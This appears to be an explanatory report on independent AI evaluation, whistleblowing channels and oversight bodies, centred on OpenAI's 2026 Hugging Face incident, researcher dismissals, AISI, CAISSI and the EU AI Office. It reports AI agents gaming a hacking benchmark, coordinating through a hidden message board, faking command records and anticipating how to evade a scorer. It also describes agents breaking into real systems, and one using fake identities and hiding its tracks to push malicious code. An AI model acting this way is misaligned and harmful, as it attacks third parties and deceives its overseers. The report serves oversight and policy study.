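Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but it acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled system of funding. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture has far more staff than METR, but it earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with AI developers.

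Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should generally receive a fair market price from those they work for. It refuses any payment that depends on the result, and it removes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. These rules prevent the crudest kind of influence, but evaluators will still want to be hired again.

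Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI reviews the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such checks are normal for anyone who will handle secrets, but they would be a problem if OpenAI used them to keep out people who had criticised it. It would help if Transluce published how many people OpenAI rejected and the reasons it gave.

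A shared fund could make evaluators less financially dependent on the companies that need them. Each company would contribute according to its size, and a separate body would choose the evaluators. This would solve only the funding problem, since each company would still control evaluators' access to it.

### OpenAI's pilot and its critics

Nobody involved in OpenAI's pilot seems to think it matches Altman's September pledge. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's own access as having "scoped rules".

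Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". She also said that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Access to Slack would let an evaluator come across a concern without anyone reporting it, but it might also lead staff to move their more candid conversations elsewhere.

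Mowshowitz is more positive about the pilot. He thinks OpenAI voluntarily allowed valuable investigations and chose credible partners for them. But OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. He takes this as a sign that the company is retreating from that promise. He hopes the pilot is a step toward full access.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the company was giving them "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokesperson, told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. The evaluators have some evidence for this, since Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

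The evaluators answer their critics mainly by saying that they can be open about their limits. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research considers the right to explain its conditions publicly essential to its agreement. These rights let readers discount a weak assessment and make it embarrassing for OpenAI to refuse reasonable requests. They help an employee much less, because an employee needs to know before speaking whether the evaluator can protect them.

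Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had been its technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI to keep the promise and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

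## What happened in the OpenAI dismissals of 2026?

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni about five weeks after METR published its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation. Part of the dispute is about what employees in their position may say to outside researchers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a string of text called a flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.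 OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the internal model as a prototype the company did not intend to release.

Perhaps 30–40% of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents stuck on those began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. On July 8, one of them started leaving messages there by creating folders with long names. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

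Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate correct flags without solving the exercises. Their written reasoning shows they expected the scoring software to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents looked for information about the scorer, and some hoped to find it in private data on Hugging Face. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13.

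OpenAI has said it discovered the problem only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

Two OpenAI employees had reportedly warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives said testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. These details come from a congressional letter citing The New York Times, as described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). In late October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers who build a monitor after an attack know what to look for, so the replay probably overstates how well it works. But the result suggests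 that the two employees had spotted a real weakness.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to analyse the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, whom METR had hired as a contractor. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

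The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, most of them about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they worked together or hid their actions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, so it did not cover the two employees' warnings about monitoring. OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. Its agents had been using similar message boards in training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's systems after July 13.

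The investigators had the contents of the main message board and, by the third visit, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom METR called forthcoming. They could ask for more data but couldn't retrieve it themselves. They also couldn't run the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

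OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

The investigators found that agents had recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined it anyway, largely to help the group's research into cheating. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of commands, because the agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another. Every case the investigators noticed was a small test, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases.

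The investigation lasted six days, which was very little time for the amount of evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. They warned that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Copies of the same model had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied to them.

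### Three dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Each has since described what the company told them.

Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and he was METR's technical point of contact during the investigation. In posts quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. By his account, the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. He says nobody told him what he had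 said wrong or when, and OpenAI put nothing in writing.

Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, also worked on the Hugging Face investigation and was trying to get AI companies to commit jointly to keeping their models' reasoning readable. He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies sharing any. According to Korbak and colleagues, he checked with his managers, understood that senior people supported the work, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI may have disagreed with him about which details were sensitive.

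Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She says the company dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting and asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. The executive's messages continued to appear alongside her own in her inbox. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes. The reason OpenAI gave her did not involve METR, so the three dismissals should not all be attributed to talking to an evaluator.

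### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On October 8, the three published a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI, including its Safety and Security Committee. They denied being the source of a September article in The Information about a new technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their efforts to limit such techniques across the industry. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised it with them.

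Korbak and colleagues argued that they had followed the working norms of the time. The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". They wrote that if conduct that was normal in September could get someone dismissed in October, everyone at the company would have to guess what was allowed. They asked for embedded evaluators and clear rules on working with outside groups, and urged OpenAI not to make its models any harder to monitor.

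OpenAI answered the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In a statement quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said the investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed. It added that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and it praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas.

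OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. But the company would not give more specific reasons, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). METR declined to comment.

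The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI has not done so. In November it signed agreements with METR and other evaluators, though on narrower terms than Altman had promised. OpenAI does not appear to have published the general rules for staff that the letter requested.

### The Signal messages

More details emerged later in October. According to Constantin, OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

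Greenblatt had been one of the three people investigating the Hugging Face attack inside OpenAI, but he was also an AI safety researcher with interests of his own. Sending him a message in August about the agents' transcripts could have been part of Korbak's job, while sending him one in September about an unreleased model might have been a serious breach. The reported facts don't show which kind of message the three people dismissed sent, if either.

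The disappearing messages are also hard to interpret. People who work on security often use them so that a stolen phone reveals less, but they can also help someone hide a leak. The researchers may have lost the best evidence in their favour when the messages disappeared. An engineer who later has to show that a conversation was harmless is better off having used a channel that keeps a record.

### Congress and California

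On October 29, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models, and the lawmakers wanted the pause to last until independent oversight was in place. They requested answers by November 13, but no reply appears to be public.

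California sued OpenAI in mid-November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". The lawsuit is about the attack, but it could force OpenAI to produce records of its staff's warnings. None of the three researchers appears to have announced a lawsuit over their dismissal.

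### What is agreed, disputed and undisclosed

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation and cited the handling of sensitive information. Nobody disputes that Korbak was the authorised contact for METR, which OpenAI had invited in. So his contact with METR was not secret whistleblowing. The public accounts don't describe any specific danger that he reported to METR against OpenAI's wishes.

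The two sides disagree about whether the three broke any rules and about OpenAI's motive. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers say they were still taking shape. Both could be right, because a company can have a clear general ban on sharing confidential information and still leave staff unsure how it applies to an evaluator who is reading confidential transcripts in the next room. The motive is harder to establish, because a company could enforce a genuine rule against people it already found troublesome and overlook the same conduct in others.

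OpenAI has not disclosed which information the three mishandled, who received it, which rules they broke or whether anyone was harmed. It may be protecting the researchers' privacy, or secrets that a fuller explanation would reveal. Neither reason would stop it from writing to them privately. Balesni publicly invited it to do so and predicted that it wouldn't, because he considers the firings a pretext. The researchers' accounts are more detailed than OpenAI's, but they come from people with reputations to defend, and outsiders can't check them against the company's records.

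An earlier case ended in similar uncertainty. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said the company had told him that a security memo was why it fired him instead of warning him. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz wrote that this, if true, sounded like retaliation, and that he had seen no denial.

This uncertainty can discourage staff from speaking openly to evaluators, even if every dismissal was justified. Employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, and the easiest precaution is to say less. METR's investigators relied on researchers answering their questions freely, and a similar investigation might now learn less from the same people.

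### Rules that would have settled the dispute

Korbak had permission to talk to METR, but permission to talk to someone doesn't establish what one may tell them. OpenAI's right to redact METR's report controlled what the public would read, not what staff could say to the investigators in conversation. Whatever protection the law gives such conversations, a neutral person could have judged this dispute much more easily if OpenAI had written down, before the investigators arrived:

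- which employees could speak to them, and on what dates that permission began and ended
- which subjects were open, such as the agents' transcripts, and which were closed, such as the design of unreleased models
- whether permission to speak to Greenblatt as METR's contractor also covered him as a Redwood researcher, and whether it continued after the report came out
- which messaging services staff could use, whether on personal phones, and how long they had to keep the messages
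- whether staff could volunteer a concern that the investigators hadn't asked about
- who would decide doubtful cases, how quickly, and whether an employee who followed that person's answer in good faith was safe from discipline
- that OpenAI would give anyone accused of a breach the rule, the date and the information in writing, and let them respond to someone outside their chain of management before it dismissed them

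With such rules, the neutral person could compare Korbak's messages with the list of open subjects and check Balesni's materials against any approval he had received. Wang's case would need different evidence, such as her request to IT and the record of when she opened the executive's email.

A company could also abuse written rules by making the list of open subjects so short that evaluators learn nothing useful. Evaluators could guard against this by asking to see the rules before agreeing to start and by publishing them with their findings.

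An engineer assigned to work with an evaluator can email their manager on the first day, without waiting for a formal policy, to ask which subjects and messaging services are allowed. They should also ask whether they may keep a copy of the answer outside the company's systems, because dismissed employees can lose access to their work email before they know what they are accused of.

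## Should national AI institutes take reports?

METR investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation and on terms OpenAI had agreed to. An engineer who reported to a national AI institute would be speaking to government staff, who aren't paid by the engineer's company and can't fine it.

Suppose the engineer thinks a hacking test ended too soon to show what a new model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) may already have the model for testing before release. AISI could give the model more time in its next round of tests, and this would look to the company like an ordinary evaluation.

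The institutes also have experience handling confidential information. According to NIST, the US centre's agreements with developers cover testing in classified settings and models with reduced safeguards. A company might be franker with an institute than with a regulator. If it admitted cutting a test short, an institute would probably run the test again, but with a regulator the admission could become evidence in a penalty case, so the company's lawyers will check every answer it gives the regulator.

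Workers who made the mistake themselves might also come forward. An engineer who wrote the faulty scoring code may be the first to notice the error, but may be especially reluctant to let an enforcement agency know. American aviation has dealt with this problem for 50 years.

### How pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while coming in to land, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain about six weeks earlier. The United pilots had told their company, but there was no way to share the warning with other airlines, according to NASA (2021).

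The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the aviation safety rules, started a reporting programme. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, explains that the FAA soon recognised that pilots would hesitate to confide in the agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA knew about flying and had no power over pilots' licences. It has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, with FAA funding, since the system opened in April 1976.

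According to the FAA, pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and others can report any incident or situation in which they believe safety was compromised. They don't have to allege that anyone broke a rule. NASA stamps the part of the form that identifies the sender and mails it back to them as proof of the report.

Specialists then read the report. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* puts their combined flying experience at more than 175,000 hours in over 90 types of aircraft, and some have done research on subjects such as fatigue and training. They look for hazards that need an immediate warning, and remove names and anything else that could identify people or companies. The anonymized reports go into a database. NASA publishes periodic findings for the public, the industry and the FAA, but it doesn't establish whether each account is true.

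By May 2017 the system had received over 1.3 million reports (NASA, 2017), an average of about 32,000 a year since it opened.

To protect the reporter, the FAA cannot ask who sent a report, and NASA cannot tell it. A federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016) also bars the FAA from using a report in enforcement. But if the FAA learns about the same event from someone else, such as a controller who saw the aircraft at the wrong altitude, it can still investigate and take legal action, according to AOPA's *NASA reports*. It will waive the penalty if the pilot broke the rule by accident, sent NASA a report within 10 days and has had no violation in the past five years.

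The policy doesn't cover accidents, crimes, or events that reveal a pilot to be unqualified or incompetent. A pilot who deliberately flew under a bridge couldn't escape a penalty by reporting it to NASA.

### Where the comparison holds

The FAA gave up direct control of the reports to get more of them. An AI regulator may face the same choice, because engineers may hesitate to report to an agency that could fine their employer or question them under oath.

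NASA also accepts reports that allege no violation, and a recipient of AI safety concerns would have to do the same. NASA can warn a whole industry as well. If a flaw in a common training method leads one company's model to hide its mistakes, competitors that use the method may have the same problem. An engineer at the first company can't warn them directly, but an institute that tests all their models could look for the flaw in each.

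### Where it breaks down

The FAA can offer pilots immunity because it imposes the penalties they fear. An AI engineer is usually more afraid of their employer, and no institute can waive a dismissal. The aviation system doesn't protect anyone from their employer either, and NASA suggests that people not save a completed report on a company computer. An AI institute would therefore have to protect engineers mainly by hiding their identities.

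That is much harder in AI. NASA can delete the airline and the flight number from a report about a confusing runway sign, and the report is still useful to pilots who land there. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so colleagues may recognise the author of a report that includes the company, the model and the training method. If an institute removes those details, there may be nothing left to learn from the report.

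NASA can also tolerate some mistaken reports because it looks for patterns among thousands. An AI institute might receive only a few dozen serious ones a year, so it would have to find out whether each was true. It would need to ask the engineer follow-up questions, perhaps for months, so it couldn't return their name without keeping a record of it.

AI also has no agreed definition of a near miss. In aviation, the distance between two aircraft can be measured, and everyone in the field knows that it matters. If an AI agent tries a password on a server it wasn't meant to access and the password fails, that might be a near miss, or it might be harmless exploration in a test built to allow it. An institute could start with a short list of events that nearly everyone would want to know about, such as an agent acting on systems outside its test or a monitor left switched off. It could extend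 the list as it learned from the reports, but for the first few years engineers would often have to guess what counts.

### The UK's institute

AISI is better equipped than the US centre. It has more than 100 technical staff and about eight times the US centre's annual allocation of $10 million, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Developers let it switch off the filters that block dangerous requests so that it can see what a model can do. It has also attacked the internal monitors that frontier AI companies use to watch their models, and it studies how to detect a model that deliberately underperforms. Its staff would understand an engineer's concern about monitoring or deliberate underperformance.

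Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the published safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the US centre. AISI also has influence in government through its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who advises the prime minister on AI.

AISI has no direct regulatory powers. It gets access through voluntary arrangements, including a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft that began in May 2026. It doesn't appear to advertise a channel for company insiders, or to be on the UK's list of bodies that workers can report to with special legal protection. An engineer who wrote to it today would be relying on the recipient's discretion.

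### When AISI's own test went wrong

In July 2026, AISI had to investigate itself over a hacking challenge it had set AI agents on a simulated network. It had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took action against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

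In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Another agent posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

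Security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed the problem on July 28, when data began leaving a test system through Tor. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Over the following days, AISI used software to search the transcripts of all 122 runs and had experts read them. It told GitHub, which hosted the project, and published an account that included its own mistakes. In October, AISI published a further study of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way.

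AISI investigated quickly and candidly, and few other bodies that might receive staff concerns could have done the same. But it had all the logs and didn't need permission to read them. If an engineer inside a company reported a similar attack, AISI would have to ask the company for the records.

AISI's mistakes matter just as much. It had deliberately left internet access open and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. It had also misconfigured some runs, which led the agent to wrongly treat the challenge as unsolvable within the limits of its task. Nobody was watching the runs live, and the agents had been misbehaving since July 25. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved.

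Someone on the testing team could have foreseen this, and so could an Anthropic employee who knew how persistent Mythos 5 was. If either had reported it to AISI, the report might have gone to the people who had chosen the settings. AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident, which was sensible, but AISI is one of METR's funders. Concerns about an institute should go to a body that is neither part of it nor funded by it, such as a parliamentary committee with its own technical adviser.

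In an earlier experiment, published in April 2026, AISI put an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation it was in, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An institute should therefore never keep reports from insiders on a system where such agents run.

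### The US centre

The US centre, now called CAISSI, has roughly 30 staff, according to CNN. The think tank IFP estimated that the centre's 2026 funding was about $15 million, including a loan from another government fund, and that it would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration had asked of it. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. At the end of September, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, with specialists in computer security, biology, chemistry and AI agents. None of the teams was hiring.

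Besides the three developers that signed testing agreements with the centre in May, Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since 2024 and have renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The centre's official remit would make it an awkward recipient of reports even if it had more money. NIST describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and tells it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". An engineer who suspects that a model has learned to hide its reasoning may not yet be able to demonstrate the risk. The centre must also represent the country against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The remit does not mention reports from workers, and no whistleblower law appears to name the centre.

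Its leadership has also changed repeatedly this year. In April, the government removed the new director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Burns's former employer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

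In June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House about reports that it had ordered the centre to stop publishing its test results. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but it has still released some work. In July it released a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. On November 24 it asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people perform tasks.

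### Access that companies can withdraw

Both institutes depend on developers' goodwill. A company that suspected an institute of collecting complaints from the company's staff might send models late, or with fewer of the records that make a test useful.

A company that shut out its own government's testers altogether would have to explain why to ministers, and perhaps to customers. This discourages companies from leaving, but less so if outsiders can't tell which ones are taking part. Khanna cited reports that the US centre had removed documents about its testing agreements from public view. An institute that took staff reports should publish which companies give it access and announce when one stops.

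An institute can test the public version of a released model without the developer's help. It needs permission mainly for internal models, which insiders know much more about than outsiders do. The institute's agreement with a company should therefore say from the start that the institute accepts reports from staff and may use its access to check them. The company could refuse to sign, but if it signed, it couldn't later complain that the institute had misled it.

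### No power to compel

Suppose AISI confirms an engineer's warning that a new model can evade its monitors, and the company decides to release it anyway. AISI can inform ministers and, if its agreement allows, the public. It can't stop the release or demand the training records that would show how the fault arose.

NASA can't ground an aircraft either, but the aviation reporting system works because NASA can pass a warning to the FAA, which can. An AI institute would need a similar partner with legal powers, like those the EU AI Office has in Europe, and a written rule about what it passes on. The rule could let it share a confirmed danger but not the name of the engineer who reported it. The partner could then open its own inquiry using the institute's test results as evidence, so the engineer wouldn't have to appear in it.

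Giving the institute itself the power to punish would be simpler, but it would recreate the distrust that led the FAA to hand its reports to NASA.

### Secrecy

A government can keep an engineer's report so secret that the engineer never learns whether anyone read it. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to Budd. CNN reported that some officials wanted to route testing through the NSA, while others said its rules for sensitive information would complicate the work.

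An engineer who wants a danger fixed quietly may not mind this secrecy. Classified handling also keeps details of weak safeguards away from people who would exploit them. But it prevents outsiders from knowing whether an institute is working hard on a report or has lost it.

NASA publishes what it learns from reports without naming the people who submitted them. An AI institute would have to publish less detail, but it could state each year how many reports it received, how many it confirmed and how long its reviews took. It could also tell each engineer whether it had finished investigating, even when it couldn't reveal the result. In both countries, the public can request government records, so the law should clearly exempt these reports to prevent companies from obtaining them that way.

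### Political control

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reported that critics feared the government might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry.

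Officials could misuse a worker's report even more easily than a test result. They could suppress a report about a company they liked or leak one about a company they were fighting. The worker would have no control over either decision, and could lose their job over a leak they had tried to avoid.

Some people welcome the move because it could bring the centre more attention and money. They have a point, since Transformer attributes much of AISI's success to its influence across government. But a future prime minister who wanted to avoid trouble for the AI industry could use the same closeness to discourage an awkward investigation.

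The aviation system limits this danger by putting its main promise in a federal regulation, which binds the FAA no matter who runs it. NASA also has an advisory committee drawn from the aviation community, according to the FAA, so the people who rely on the promise have some way to notice if NASA breaks it.

AISI has the skills to offer something similar, but it should wait until Parliament has protected both the reports and the people who send them. The US centre would need the same protection from Congress, and a permanent director whom the White House couldn't dismiss for an unwelcome finding. Until then, an engineer who wants either institute to look into something should have a lawyer approach it without naming the engineer or their company. Before sending the report, the engineer should get written terms on who will see it.

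## Can regulators understand and act on a report?

If AISI confirms that a new model can evade monitoring, it has to rely on the company to act voluntarily. A regulator can demand the training records, but its staff need to know that the records exist and be able to understand them. The European AI Office has both legal powers and its own technology specialists. In the United States, an engineer's main options are to report to state lawyers, an emergency agency or elected politicians, who may need outside technical help.

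### The EU's whistleblower tool

The European AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in late November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) called it the world's first AI-specialised channel. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models can use it, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. An engineer in San Francisco could use it too, but EU protection against retaliation covers only people whose contracts fall under EU law.

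The engineer can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. According to the European Commission, a secure inbox lets them follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving a name. The AI Office, unlike NASA, could therefore keep asking them questions for months without learning who they are.

When the tool opened, AIWI wrote that three dedicated staff members receive all the reports. That may be enough if serious cases are as rare as AIWI's founder expects. AIWI described the channel as "expert-staffed" but didn't say whether any of the three had trained or tested a model. The office's specialists and outside panel could help, but someone first has to recognise that a report needs them.

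The office has also promised not to share identifying information with third parties unless the reporter consents. If an engineer describes an unusual training method, the office will probably ask for consent before showing the description to an outside expert, who might recognise the company from it.

According to Pingen, the office has seven working days to confirm receipt of a report made through the tool, fourteen working days to say whether it is competent to handle the case, and three months to give feedback, or six in exceptional circumstances. An engineer who reports on September 1 should therefore know by about September 21 whether the office will take the case. They should hear what it has done by December 1, but might have to wait until March.

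The office can meet all of these deadlines without having fixed anything. The Commission's description of the tool also gives no figures on how many people have used it, how quickly the office replied or what happened next.

### What falls outside the tool's scope

The Commission invites reports of "harmful practices" as well as violations of the AI Act, so an engineer doesn't have to identify which article a company broke. But the office can use its legal powers only to enforce the Act. If a report concerns another law, staff can refer it to a national authority.

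The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep their systems secure. These duties overlap with common safety concerns. Suppose an engineer thinks a new model hides its reasoning. If the engineer reports only that "the model seems deceptive", a lawyer might not know what to do. If the engineer reports that "the company's risk assessment leaves out an experiment in which the model deceived its monitors", the lawyer can identify a duty the company may have breached.

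An engineer could easily pick the wrong form, because the office runs three channels. One of them, the European Commission's complaints tool, is open to anyone but requires a name and contact details. It does not cover Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which contain the main duties for general-purpose models. Someone who used it to report a rigged safety test would give up their anonymity to a channel that does not handle such reports. The remaining channel is for companies that build products on another provider's model.

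Other cases should go to national regulators. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* explains that the right authority depends on the type of AI system and the rule at issue. This matters more to someone at a hospital that uses an AI system than to people at frontier AI companies, whose models fall under the AI Office.

### What the AI Office can compel

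The office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Suppose an engineer reports that a team stopped a hacking test after an hour and called the model safe. The office could ask the company for the test's plan and logs. The Act lets the Commission fine a company that supplies incorrect or misleading information in reply, so altering the logs would be a separate offence.

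If the documents don't settle the matter, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. The Act allows it to appoint independent experts and to demand access to the model, including its source code. The experts could then run the hacking test for ten hours. If the results were alarming, the Commission could require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it.

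Neither private evaluators nor AISI can take a model off the market. But removal from the market is no threat to a company that uses the model only internally, and insiders' most valuable reports are often about internal models. People also disagree about whether the Act covers what companies do with these models before release.

### The first test of the office's powers

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By August 1, the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

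OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the EU AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

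On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations before the end of the month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

Almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had sent questions and was reading the answers. METR had published its findings in August. It could move faster partly because OpenAI had invited it, but the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards. The Commission could ask about security and monitoring without OpenAI's agreement.

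The legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. Both incidents happened during tests, and in October legal experts questioned whether the Act covered them. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

There are arguments for both readings. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased prototype, so OpenAI could argue the whole episode was research. But some ran on a model that was already public, and the Act's exemption for work before release doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The drafters presumably meant deliberate trials, so it's unclear whether that limit applies to a test that reached the real world by accident.

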